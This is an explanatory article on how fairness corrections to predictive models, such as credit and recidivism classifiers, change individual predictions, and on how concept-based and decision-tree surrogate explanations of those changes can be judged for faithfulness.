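# Concept-based explanations of what a fairness correction changes in a model's predictions, and their faithfulness

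## What a fairness correction is and what explaining its changes involves

A fairness correction is a change to a predictive model that makes its decisions less unequal between groups, such as women and men. Lenders, insurers, employers and courts use these models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan or release a defendant. After a correction, some people get a different decision than the old model would have given them. A small body of research tries to identify these people and explain why their decisions changed, using descriptions a person can understand, such as "older applicants with short credit histories", rather than thousands of numerical weights.

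A lender might have a credit model that statisticians have checked on fresh data, experts have tested on awkward cases, and loan officers have learned to predict reasonably well. The lender then finds that the model approves men much more often than women, and decides to make it fairer. Training a replacement is easy, but the earlier checks may not hold for the new model unless somebody can say where it behaves differently. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) starts from this problem. Its method, COMMOD, learns the correction itself through concepts, and is meant to describe how the new model differs from the old one rather than how the new one works.

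How much re-testing a lender is required to do varies by jurisdiction. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the 2011 guidance for banks. It still discusses validation and monitoring, but according to RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026), one of the issuing agencies says that it "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements". Re-testing a changed model is therefore sound practice for a U.S. bank, but this guidance does not require it.

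### Two ways to count unfairness

The original model is f and the corrected model is g. Each turns a person's features x into a logit, a score that can be any number. A positive logit means a probability above 0.5, and the person gets the favourable prediction. The sensitive attribute S records group membership and is 0 or 1 in the simplest case. Both models are meant to predict the true outcome y.

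Demographic parity requires that both groups receive the favourable prediction at the same rate, whatever their true outcomes. The p-rule measures how close a model comes to this by dividing the lower group's rate by the higher group's. A value of 1 is parity, and 0.8 is a common threshold. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) notes that researchers have tied this threshold to an "80% rule" in the legal literature. The paper proposes a different measure, equalized odds, which takes the true outcome, y, into account. It requires both groups to have the same rate of favourable predictions among people with y = 1 (the true positive rate) and also among people with y = 0 (the false positive rate).

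Test counts from *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) illustrate the difference. The paper uses US census records from the Adult dataset to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It compares a model trained without a correction to one trained with a correction aimed at equalized odds. The results below treat a high predicted income as the favourable prediction.

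| | Women, f | Women, g | Men, f | Men, g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5,421 | 5,421 | 10,860 | 10,860 |
| Favourable predictions | 445 | 640 | 2,759 | 2,373 |
| Rate of favourable predictions | 8.2% | 11.8% | 25.4% | 21.9% |
| True positive rate | 55.1% | 55.4% | 63.3% | 56.5% |
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |

The correction raises the p-rule from 0.32 to 0.54, which is still far from parity. But g very nearly satisfies equalized odds, since the gaps in the two error rates add up to less than 0.02, compared with 0.15 under f.

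The true incomes explain this. In the test set, 11% of the women and 30% of the men earned more than $50,000, so even a perfectly accurate model would have a p-rule of only 0.36. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because it rules out such a model, and because a lender could satisfy it by approving qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as the percentages match. Their case is weaker where past discrimination shaped the recorded outcomes, because equalized odds takes those records as given. When the groups' true rates differ, demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration (scores that match observed frequencies) cannot all hold at once, as Popoola and Sheppard (2026) explain in their survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

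Neither measure shows which people received a different prediction. The table shows 195 more favourable predictions for women and 386 fewer for men. Splitting those totals by true income shows that the prediction must have changed for at least 581 of the 16,281 people. The real number could be much higher, because a woman who gains and a woman who loses cancel out in the totals. In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) study the changed set, which contains every person x with f(x) ≠ g(x). They illustrate the problem with two corrected models that have the same accuracy and p-rule, although one refuses a man whom f accepted and the other accepts a woman whom f refused.

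### Corrections before, during and after training

Developers can intervene at three points. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by resampling it, so that an ordinary model trained on it is less biased. In-processing changes the training procedure, often by adding a penalty for unfairness to the quantity that training minimises. Post-processing adjusts f's outputs without changing f, for example by setting a separate approval threshold for each group.

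The choice of method affects how easily the changes can be explained. With fixed group thresholds, the explanation is simple, because a prediction changes exactly when the person's score lies between the old threshold and the new one for their group. Equalized odds sometimes requires randomised thresholds, in which case chance decides some of the changes. Group thresholds also require S for every new applicant, which the lender may not have. Pre-processing and in-processing can avoid that requirement, but they normally build g without reference to f, so the procedure doesn't record what changed.

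COMMOD and some earlier work on explaining corrections both build on adversarial debiasing, an in-processing method. Zhang and colleagues train two models together. The predictor produces a score for y, and the adversary learns to predict S from that score. If the adversary predicts S better than it could from the group sizes alone, the score carries information about group membership, and the next training step adjusts the predictor to make S harder to predict. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives y, so the score helps it only if it contains information about S that y does not.

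Write L_P for the predictor's loss and L_A for the adversary's loss, and take both gradients with respect to the predictor's weights. Each training step subtracts a multiple of this expression from those weights:

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A

The first term reduces the predictor's errors. The second removes the part of that step that lies along the adversary's gradient, since moving in that direction could help the adversary. The third raises the adversary's loss, and α controls how strongly. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the best possible adversary does no better than it would without the score, the predictions are independent of S, which is demographic parity. In practice, their training ran into local minima and often ended up closer to demographic parity than to the equalized odds they wanted, until they increased α as training went on.

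That expression does not specify which people should get a new prediction, how many should, or which features should account for the change. Any solution will do if it defeats the adversary without losing too much accuracy, so these details remain to be explained even after the correction has worked.

### Concepts, and two ways of using them

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a function that gives every input a number between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means the concept is absent, 1 means it is present, and values in between mean it is present to some degree. A concept for photographs might be "has wheels", and one for loan applications might be "steady employment", computed from years in the current job and the number of recent employers.

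One use of concepts is to measure how sensitive a trained model is to them without changing the model. The best-known method is TCAV, introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017). To find out whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras, an analyst feeds it pictures of striped things and random pictures. A chosen layer turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the analyst trains a linear classifier on these lists to separate the striped pictures from the random ones. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents "striped". The analyst then moves the layer's values for each zebra picture a tiny step in that direction and checks whether the zebra score rises. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which it does.

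Since any set of pictures yields some direction, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. This guards against meaningless directions, but a concept that passes can still have a misleading name, because the analyst chooses the name while the direction captures whatever the example pictures have in common. When they sorted photos of stripes by closeness to a "CEO" concept, pinstripes ranked first, presumably because the CEOs in the example photos wore suits.

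The other use builds concepts into the model. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a model in which one part predicts the concepts from the input and a second part predicts the outcome from those concepts alone. Its main example grades arthritis in knee x-rays through ten clinical variables, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can overwrite that value, and the model recomputes the grade. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays (a typical error of 0.42 grade points, against 0.44 for an ordinary network). It was less accurate at telling 200 bird species apart, where the best bottleneck model got 20% wrong and the ordinary network 17.5%.

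Koh and colleagues also tried to predict the same clinical variables from the ordinary network after training, with an error of 0.68 against 0.53 for the bottleneck model. A concept can't explain a model very well if the model never learned it. This favours bottlenecks, with two reservations. Overwriting the "bone spur" value shows how the model uses that number, not how bone spurs affect knees. The number can also contain information beyond the concept it is named after, a problem called leakage. According to *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), the second part of the model then relies on the leaked information rather than on the concepts.

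For a fairness correction, the two uses lead to different projects. An analyst can measure concept sensitivities in both f and g and compare them. Or a developer can make the correction itself depend on concepts, as COMMOD does. Its concepts are weighted sums of a few input columns, and it learns them during training without anyone naming them first.

### Explaining f, explaining g, explaining the difference

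A good explanation of f and a good explanation of g may not together explain the change, as a toy example from Zhang and colleagues shows. Its two features are r, which is group membership (0 or 1), and u, a noisy measurement that helps to predict y and is one unit higher on average in group 1. Ordinary training gives f a logit of about 0.7u + 0.7r. Adversarial training for demographic parity gives g a logit of about 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6.

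By any ordinary measure of feature importance, u matters greatly in both models. Multiplying g's logit by 7/6 gives 0.7u − 0.7r + 0.7 and changes no decisions, because the sign stays the same. Subtracting f then leaves 0.7 − 1.4r, which does not depend on u. The correction therefore adds 0.7 to every score in group 0 and subtracts 0.7 from every score in group 1. (Without the rescaling, the difference includes a small u term, −0.1u, next to −1.3r.) Someone who explained f and g separately would rank u at or near the top both times, and would learn nothing about the correction from that ranking.

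Comparing explanations can just as easily make a correction look dramatic when it changed hardly any predictions. In *Explainability for fair machine learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) retrained a model on the Adult data to suppress the influence of sex. They explained both versions with Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its features, and the value for sex dropped to zero. Yet the two versions agreed on more than 98% of the test cases, and the gap between the groups' rates fell only from 0.193 to 0.184, because the retrained model used marital status and relationship as proxies for sex.

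Several published methods nevertheless compare explanations of the two models. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025) compares Shapley explanations of a baseline and a corrected model, and finds that the correction generally spread influence over more features. This helps explain how the two models are built, but the lender asked about decisions. *Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations* (2021) computes a distance between the two models' explanations at the same data point, but defines it only for points that both models classify correctly. At those points f and g agree, so the definition excludes every prediction change.

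In *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*, Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023) explain the difference between f and g directly. They label each case 1 if f and g disagree and 0 if they agree, then fit a readable model to those labels. The explanation leaves out the direction of the change, since a new approval and a new refusal both get the label 1.

### What it means for such an explanation to be faithful

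Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's prediction. They distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and from readability. A two-line rule about age and income can be easy to read and sound right to loan officers, yet misrepresent the model's reasoning. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a plausible explanation and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

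Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human raters can't measure faithfulness, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. Better performance by users doesn't show faithfulness either, since explanations that merely look tidier when the model is right would help users and still misdescribe the model. A claim that a model is interpretable by design has to pass the same tests as an explanation produced afterwards, and this applies equally to a correction built from concepts. Jacovi and Goldberg also think perfect faithfulness is out of reach, and they ask for it to be assessed by degree rather than as present or absent. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers can't observe a model's decision process directly and have to rely on proxy tests whose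 conclusions vary across tasks and models.

A fairness correction is in one respect an easier case. Whoever holds both f and g can run them on any input and see precisely where the outputs part. What stays hidden is why the training arrived at that g. Faithfulness to a correction therefore comes apart into three questions:

1. **Function.** Does the account match the function that turns f into g?
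2. **People.** Does it pick out the people whose predictions changed, and the direction of the change?
3. **Reason.** Does it give the reason the fairness objective produced that change?

In the toy example, the answer about the function is "add 0.7 in group 0, subtract 0.7 in group 1", which is exactly right with the rescaled g. The lender can't tell from this whose decisions changed, because everybody's score moved and most people stayed on the same side of zero. Solving for the thresholds identifies those people. The original model accepts members of group 0 when u is above 0 and members of group 1 when u is above −1, and the corrected model swaps these thresholds. Decisions therefore change for everyone with u between −1 and 0, from rejection to acceptance in group 0 and from acceptance to rejection in group 1. Given how Zhang and colleagues generate u, that is about 26% of group 0 and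 16% of group 1, and the acceptance rates go from 50% and 92% to 76% in both groups.

The function depends only on group membership, but the feature u alone determines who is in the changed set. Group membership determines only the direction of each person's change. An explanation that named group membership and omitted u would describe the function perfectly but would be useless for finding the files that need a second look.

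Neither answer explains why r ended up with a negative weight. The reason is that u is on average one unit higher in group 1, so the adversary could still infer the group from a score based on u alone. The term −0.6r cancels that difference. Inspecting f and g alone cannot reveal this, because it depends on how u is distributed across the groups and on what the training penalised. The explanation can be tested by generating new data in which u has the same distribution in both groups and running the same correction, after which the negative weight on r should disappear.

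## Which predictions a fairness correction changes

In the toy example, the correction had a formula, so anyone could work out whose decisions changed. They could not have worked this out from the fairness target alone. A lender that requires a p-rule of 0.8 fixes only the ratio between two approval rates, and many different sets of changed decisions produce that ratio. Some sets consist of new approvals and others of new refusals, and even two sets of the same kind and size may have no one in common.

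### What a given number of changes does to the p-rule

Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and f accepts 30 from the disadvantaged group and 60 from the other. The p-rule is 0.30/0.60, or 0.50. Accepting ten more people from the disadvantaged group raises it to 0.40/0.60, or 0.67, while refusing ten of those accepted from the other group raises it only to 0.30/0.50, or 0.60. Now suppose the disadvantaged group has 200 members and f accepts 60 of them. The p-rule again starts at 0.50, but ten more acceptances raise it to 0.35/0.60, or 0.583, and ten refusals raise it more, to 0.30/0.50, or 0.60.

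To get the general condition, let a be the number of people f accepts from the disadvantaged group, which has n_a members, and b the number it accepts from the other group, which has n_b. A correction makes K changes, of which α are acceptances in the disadvantaged group and K − α are refusals in the other. The new p-rule is

(n_b / n_a) · (a + α) / (b − K + α)

and its derivative with respect to α is

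(n_b / n_a) · (b − K − a) / (b − K + α)²

The sign depends only on b − K − a, which does not contain α. So the p-rule either rises all the way or falls all the way as the mix shifts towards acceptances, and the best mix is all of one kind. Acceptances win when a + K is less than b, and refusals win when it is more. Di Gennaro and colleagues prove that an all-or-nothing split is best for any K too small to reach parity. (The derivative printed in their proof has a and b the wrong way round in the numerator, but the rule they draw from it is the right one.)

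The group sizes drop out because the ratio depends on proportional changes. One acceptance raises a by 1/a of its value and one refusal lowers b by 1/b of its value, so changing the smaller count moves the ratio more. If the disadvantaged group is no larger than the other, acceptances raise the ratio more than refusals do for every K short of parity, since acceptances alone would reach parity by the time a + K equals b. Refusals can raise it more only when the disadvantaged group is larger.

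With the Adult test counts from the previous section, reaching parity would take about 930 changes through acceptances alone and about 1,870 through refusals alone.

This assumes that the lender measures parity with a ratio. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the difference between the two groups' rates. Each change then narrows the gap by one divided by the size of that person's group, so its effect depends on group size and not on how many people were accepted. The table compares the two measures after ten changes.

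| Accepted by f (disadvantaged group; other group) | p-rule, ten acceptances | p-rule, ten refusals | Gap, ten acceptances | Gap, ten refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 100; 60 of 100 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 60 of 200; 60 of 100 | 0.583 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 30 of 150; 60 of 100 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

In the last row the ratio favours acceptances and the difference favours refusals, although both are standard measures of demographic parity.

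A similar result holds for equalized odds, which Di Gennaro and colleagues measure by adding the gaps in true positive and false positive rates. Changing the prediction for one group member with y = 1 moves the group's true positive rate by one over the number of such members, and the false positive rate works the same way for members with y = 0. While the gaps stay open, all K changes should therefore go to the combination of group and label with the fewest people. In the Adult test set, that is the roughly 600 high-earning women, and accepting about 50 more of them would close the gap in true positive rates. A real correction has to change more predictions than this, because the high earners can't be identified with certainty when the model is deployed.

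### Choosing the people

This arithmetic doesn't determine which individuals' predictions change. In the first example, f refuses 70 members of the disadvantaged group. There are about 400 billion ways to choose ten of them to accept, and all of them give a p-rule of 0.67.

Asking for few changes doesn't determine which predictions change either. *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes* (2024) makes a small number of prediction changes an explicit goal alongside accuracy and fairness, and COMMOD later does the same. This goal rules out corrections that change more predictions than necessary, but it can't distinguish between the 400 billion corrections considered here, which all make exactly ten changes.

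Preserving accuracy narrows the choice of which predictions to change. Let p be the probability that a person's true outcome is the favourable one. Dai and colleagues start from the most accurate possible classifier and show that reversing its prediction for that person reduces the expected number of correct predictions by |2p − 1|. The reduction is 0.10 for someone with p = 0.55 and 0.90 for someone with p = 0.95. Reaching parity with the least loss of accuracy therefore means reversing the least certain predictions first within each group. This removed the whole gap while lowering accuracy by less than half a percentage point on the German Credit and Heritage Health datasets, and by slightly more than two points on Adult. These figures are a best case, because the calculation allows any assignment of predictions to people, including ones that no ordinary training procedure would find.

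Real corrections seem to follow roughly the same pattern. Krco and colleagues found that most methods mainly changed f's least confident predictions. But a correction can swap the people who received those predictions for one another with almost no loss of accuracy. Reversing the prediction for someone at 0.56 rather than someone at 0.55 loses, on average, an extra 0.02 of a correct prediction. That is far too little to detect in a test set, and a model's estimate of p is rarely accurate to two decimal places anyway.

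### Five methods on the same data

Krco and colleagues measured how much this freedom matters in practice. Their study, FRAME, uses five tabular datasets: Adult, COMPAS (criminal defendants, with reoffending as the outcome), a Dutch census, a bank's marketing records and a set of credit-card clients. For each dataset, they trained one neural network, f, for accuracy alone and compared it with corrected models tuned to reach similar accuracy and fairness.

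These five methods aim for demographic parity. Learning fair representations re-encodes the data before training. Adversarial debiasing and exponentiated gradient reduction build fairness into training. Reject option classification reverses predictions that f made with low confidence, and the threshold optimizer sets a separate threshold for each group.

The methods changed predictions for largely different people. Krco and colleagues found that on every dataset, fewer than 9% of the predictions changed by at least one method were changed by all of them. For the demographic parity methods on the credit data, the share was below 2%.

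The second figure is less striking because the two methods changed very different numbers of cases on the credit data. Reject option classification changed 0.42% of cases and exponentiated gradient reduction changed 18.41%, so the overlap could have been at most about 2.3%, even if the larger set had contained the whole smaller one. On Adult and COMPAS, the sets are much closer in size and could have overlapped by more than 40%, so the low figure there reflects a real difference in whose predictions the two methods change.

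The methods' "similar" accuracies also differed considerably on COMPAS, from 62% for exponentiated gradient reduction to 73% for adversarial debiasing, compared with 74% for the original model f. Losing 12 points of accuracy requires reversing at least 12% of the predictions, so some of the disagreement on COMPAS comes from comparing a worse model with better ones. On Adult, three of the methods had accuracies within 1.5 points of each other and p-rules of 0.90 to 0.93, but they made very different decisions. The original model accepted 28% of men and 9% of women. Learning fair representations accepted between 17% and 18% of both groups, and adversarial debiasing accepted about 14% of both. Reject option classification kept the women's acceptance rate the same and lowered the men's to 9%. An applicant is about twice as likely to be accepted under learning fair representations as under reject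 option classification.

Reject option classification thus reached parity on Adult by refusing more men, without accepting a larger share of women. This takes roughly twice as many changes as accepting more women would. Most of the other methods also relied mainly on refusing men. They optimise accuracy and parity, not the number of decisions they change.

Some changes worked against parity. On Adult, more than 37% of the changes made by exponentiated gradient reduction, and more than 15% of those made by learning fair representations, took a favourable prediction away from a woman or gave one to a man. For exponentiated gradient reduction, these changes affected about 7% of everyone in the test set. Krco and colleagues think that many of them are side effects of larger shifts that keep the model accurate. That is plausible, but if a lender refused a woman because of such a change and told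 her that it had served equality between the sexes, the explanation would be false.

Larger comparisons also show that the direction of change varies. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods on 44 tabular tasks. Depending on the method, the rate of favourable predictions rose strongly for the disadvantaged group in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks and fell strongly for the other group in 31.3% to 62.5%. Corrections of tabular models therefore commonly raise one group's rate and lower the other's, whereas the arithmetic above would have changed predictions in only one group. Chen and colleagues also tried applying a leading method only to the disadvantaged group. This preserved the other group's benefits, and overall acceptance was only 0.01 higher on average than when the method was applied to everyone. A lender can therefore choose the direction of the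 changes as a matter of policy before training a model.

The correction method a lender ends up with may depend partly on chance. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, simulated audits that compare several corrections and recommend one. With complete data on race and sex, rerunning the audit with a different random seed changed the recommendation in 53.8% of comparisons. The seed also affected which records the audit sampled, so chance in training accounts for only part of these changes.

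### Retraining the same method

Krco and colleagues also ran each method ten times with f fixed. The table gives the share of all test cases that a demographic parity method changed in an average run, then the share it changed in every run.

| Method | Adult, average | Adult, all ten | COMPAS, average | COMPAS, all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial debiasing | 11.55% | 4.15% | 16.54% | 1.51% |
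| Learning fair representations | 11.66% | 2.40% | 24.51% | 3.25% |
| Exponentiated gradient reduction | 18.89% | 0.06% | 31.12% | 29.70% |
| Threshold optimizer | 8.57% | 8.49% | 15.98% | 13.52% |
| Reject option classification | 11.17% | 11.17% | 13.64% | 13.64% |

On COMPAS, each run of adversarial debiasing changed the predictions for about one defendant in six, but only about one in 66 had their prediction changed in every run. Two runs could still overlap substantially, because the second figure excludes even a person whose prediction changes in nine runs out of ten. Suppose that 21.6% of defendants are candidates for a change, and that each run changes any given candidate's prediction with probability 0.77. That reproduces both figures, and two such runs would share about 62% of the people whose predictions either of them changed. The figures would also fit a small group whose predictions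 change in every run, plus different people in each run. For exponentiated gradient reduction on Adult, the same calculation gives a probability of about 0.53, so even if changes are confined to a fixed pool of candidates, which is a generous assumption, a run is only slightly more likely than not to change a given candidate's prediction.

Retraining a model changes its predictions somewhat even without a fairness target, and FRAME does not separate these changes from those caused by the fairness target. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) separate them in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*. They trained ten ordinary models, differing only in their random seeds, to predict student performance, and the models mostly agreed with each other. After they applied a fairness correction to each model, predictions stayed consistent for roughly half of the students, but for 20%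 they were comparable to a coin flip. The corrected models had nearly the same accuracy and fairness scores, so those scores alone would not have revealed the inconsistency.

Adding a fairness requirement can increase the number of equally good models, and those models can disagree about individual people. Long and colleagues show this with a small example. A model accepts everyone whose score on a single feature exceeds a threshold. Without a fairness requirement, one threshold, 0, makes the fewest errors, and the average gap in error rates between the groups is 0.15. If the gap must be at most 0.1, the threshold has to move to one of two places, which are equally accurate and equally fair. People whose scores fall between these two thresholds get a different decision depending on which one training finds.

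The most reassuring evidence comes from Catalonia, where prisons use a statistical tool to assess the risk of reoffending. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) found 78 alternative models that were accurate and whose errors were more even across groups. Two models picked at random gave a random person the same prediction 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed for nearly 70% of people. The disagreements were mostly about people near the decision boundary. Singh and Castillo suggest that their additional requirements may have increased agreement, since every model had to lower its risk score when a prisoner made progress in rehabilitation.

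Two corrected models that agree on 91% of people can still differ a lot in whose predictions they change. With two classes, they differ on a person exactly when one of them has changed f's prediction and the other hasn't. If each correction changes the predictions for 10% of people and the corrected models disagree on 9%, then both corrections change 5.5% and at least one changes 14.5%. Only 38% of the people affected by either correction are therefore affected by both. Most people are far from the decision boundary and keep their prediction under any reasonable correction, which raises overall agreement even when the corrections affect different people.

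Both groups of researchers propose remedies. Long and colleagues average the scores of many corrected models and prove that disagreement between two such averages shrinks exponentially as the number of models grows. On Brazilian exam data, averages of 30 models varied no more than ordinary uncorrected models. Singh and Castillo give each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models produces, so that uncertainty counts in the prisoner's favour. This policy had higher balanced accuracy than averaging or choosing a model at random. Both remedies make the correction harder to explain, because g is an average of 30 models in the first, and different people get their scores from different models in the second.

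### One explanation for one correction

An explanation of prediction changes therefore describes a particular g, trained with a particular method and seed, rather than what demographic parity requires. Of the three questions about faithfulness, those about the function and the people can still be answered exactly, because the lender deploys one model and can compare it with f case by case. These answers apply only until the lender retrains the model.

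It is harder to explain why a correction changed a particular person's prediction. Suppose adversarial debiasing changes a man's prediction from favourable to unfavourable. The requirement to treat women and men equally is part of the reason, but another run of the same method might have met it without changing his prediction. The lender can check this by retraining the model with, say, ten random seeds and counting how often his prediction changes. If it changes every time, the reason lies in the data and the method. If it changes only four times, chance is part of the reason, and an explanation that mentions only his short credit history overstates the role of that history.

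The evidence gives little support for assuming that concepts are steadier than individuals, so that each run changes different people of the same kind. When Krco and colleagues retrained their methods, the features that distinguished one method's changed cases from another's varied. Singh and Castillo found that models' predictions agreed closely even though their coefficients differed greatly. An analyst who based explanations on those coefficients could give quite different accounts of two models that make the same prediction for nearly everyone.

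A defender of post-processing can reply that much of this trouble is avoidable. Reject option classification is deterministic and changed the same people in all ten FRAME runs, and the threshold optimizer changed nearly the same people in each run on the Adult dataset. This is a good argument for a lender that is allowed to use group membership at decision time, because the explanation does not depend on a random seed.

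However, this stability depends on keeping the same f. Long and colleagues applied reject option classification to ten versions of f trained with different seeds, and for half of the cases the outputs varied much more than the uncorrected scores had. Part of the increase comes from how they measured it, because the method outputs 0 or 1 instead of a graded score, so every disagreement counts at full size. Leveraging, another correction they tested, produced models that agreed on 90% of cases, so this instability is not inevitable.

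Under equalized odds, the changed cases are less consistent across runs. On Adult, the threshold optimizer for that criterion changed 4.61% of cases in an average run but only 1.56% in every run, perhaps because equalized odds can require randomised thresholds. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) uses randomised thresholds to satisfy several fairness criteria at once with as few expected changes as possible.

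A repeatable rule can also be a bad one. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, applied six corrections to a model that predicts which students at an Ontario college will complete their programmes. Two of the implementations identified disadvantaged groups by their size, and as a result favoured groups that were already better off. Running such a rule again on the same records would identify the same group as disadvantaged, so the college would have to look at who gained, and by what rule, to discover the mistake.

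## Describing the changed cases afterwards with a simpler model

To find out who gained and who lost from a correction, a lender can run f and g on the same records and list every case where they differ. The list is exact, but it may have thousands of rows, which makes patterns hard to see. A common next step is to fit a surrogate to the list, usually a small decision tree, and read its rules instead. This needs only the outputs of f and g, so it works with any correction method.

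### From a list of cases to a few rules

Rida and colleagues call their version of this procedure DeltaXplainer. It has four steps:

1. Pool the training records of f and g. After a fairness correction, these are usually the same records.
2. Run both models on every record. Label the record 1 if their predictions differ and 0 if they match.
3. Fit a decision tree to the labels. The tree sorts records by one yes-or-no test at a time, such as "income above 40,000", until each record reaches an end point, or leaf. A leaf predicts whichever label most of its records have.
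4. Keep the branches that end in a leaf predicting 1, and write each one as a rule. Several tests on the same feature become a single range, such as "age between 30 and 50".

The only setting the analyst chooses is the minimum number of records per leaf. A higher minimum gives fewer and shorter rules. The rules never overlap, because every record ends up in exactly one leaf.

In the toy example from the first section, decisions changed for everyone with u between −1 and 0, so a simpler model would describe the changed set exactly with one rule. That rule would not mention group membership, so it would not show that these people gained in group 0 and lost in group 1. An analyst can fix this by using three labels (gained, lost and unchanged), which gives one rule for each group.

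Rida and colleagues illustrate the method with synthetic loan data. They raised the ages, salaries and education levels in part of the data, retrained the model, and got four rules that cover 6.4% of the records. All four require a salary above about 170,825. The largest covers 199 records and also requires an education level above 9.17 and an age of at most 129.62 (the impossible ages come from the artificial shift). A user can see at once that the two models differ only for very high salaries, where the shift had moved the data.

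### Scoring the rules

Suppose a correction changes the predictions for 80 of 1,000 people. A rule marks 120 people as having changed predictions and is correct for 60 of them.

| | Marked by the rule | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction changed | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Prediction unchanged | 60 | 860 | 920 |

The rule is right about 60 + 860 = 920 of the 1,000 people, so its accuracy is 92%. Labelling everyone's prediction as unchanged would give the same accuracy, because most predictions didn't change. Accuracy therefore can't be used to distinguish the two.

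Precision and recall ignore the 860. Precision is the share of marked people whose predictions changed, 60/120 = 0.50. Recall is the share of changed people whom the rule marks, 60/80 = 0.75. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × 0.50 × 0.75 / (0.50 + 0.75) = 0.60

The rule that nobody changed has a recall and an F1 score of 0. Haldar, Saha and colleagues point out in *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models* that marking everybody as changed gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of changed cases. Here that share is 0.08, so the F1 score is 0.15. The rule in the example is therefore about six times as precise as picking people at random.

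Recall matters most if the lender wants to use the rule to find changed decisions and re-check them, because the rule misses 20 of the 80 files and reviewers will never see those. Precision matters more for telling an applicant that her decision changed because she fits the rule. Half the people who fit it kept their old decision, so something else must separate her from them.

### Which changes a small tree can describe

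Rida and colleagues tested DeltaXplainer on models retrained after a change in the data, not on fairness corrections. They trained f on the first part of a dataset, altered the rest, and trained g on both parts together. They altered the data in three ways: adding random noise to some features, shuffling feature values between records, and shifting some features by a fixed amount. The table gives averages over ten runs on ELEC2, a dataset about electricity prices.

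| Alteration | Smallest leaf | Rules | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1 record | 61.5 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Noise | 1% of records | 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Shuffling | 1 record | 549.6 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Shuffling | 1% of records | 30.3 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Shift | 1 record | 45.0 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Shift | 1% of records | 7.5 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

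When the changed cases are close together, as they are after a shift, seven or eight rules describe most of them. When they are few and scattered, the tree misses most of them even with 60 rules, and its accuracy doesn't reveal this. On one version of the synthetic loan data with added noise, accuracy was 0.99 but recall was only 0.12.

With larger leaves, the tree often produced no rules at all, because the majority vote in step 3 lets a leaf predict a change only if more than half of its people changed. In the example with 1,000 people, 80 changed. If each leaf must hold at least 100 people, a rule requires more than 50 of those 80 to fall into one leaf. If each leaf must hold at least 250, a rule would require more than 125 changed people, so no rule is possible. The majority vote also labels a leaf "no change" and drops it from the explanation even if 45% of its people changed, against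 8% overall. An analyst can avoid this by listing the share of changed cases in every leaf and ignoring the majority label.

A fairness correction probably falls between the easy and the hard cases. Some corrections, such as reject option classification, reverse predictions that f made with low confidence, so the changed cases lie in a band along f's decision boundary. If one feature determines the score, the band is a range of that feature. If the score adds up a dozen features, the band runs diagonally across all of them, and a tree that tests one feature at a time needs many small boxes to cover it. Giving the tree f's score as an extra feature would solve this problem, and two rules would then be enough to describe a correction by group thresholds. But a loan officer who reads the rule "women with scores between 0.42 and 0.50" learns very little about who these women are.

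### Imitating both models at once

An analyst can also fit one tree to f and another to g, and see where the two trees disagree. Each tree predicts a class, so the comparison gives the direction of every change. However, two trees grown separately rarely use the same tests. In experiments by Haldar and colleagues, listing the regions where the trees differed took an average of 337 rules.

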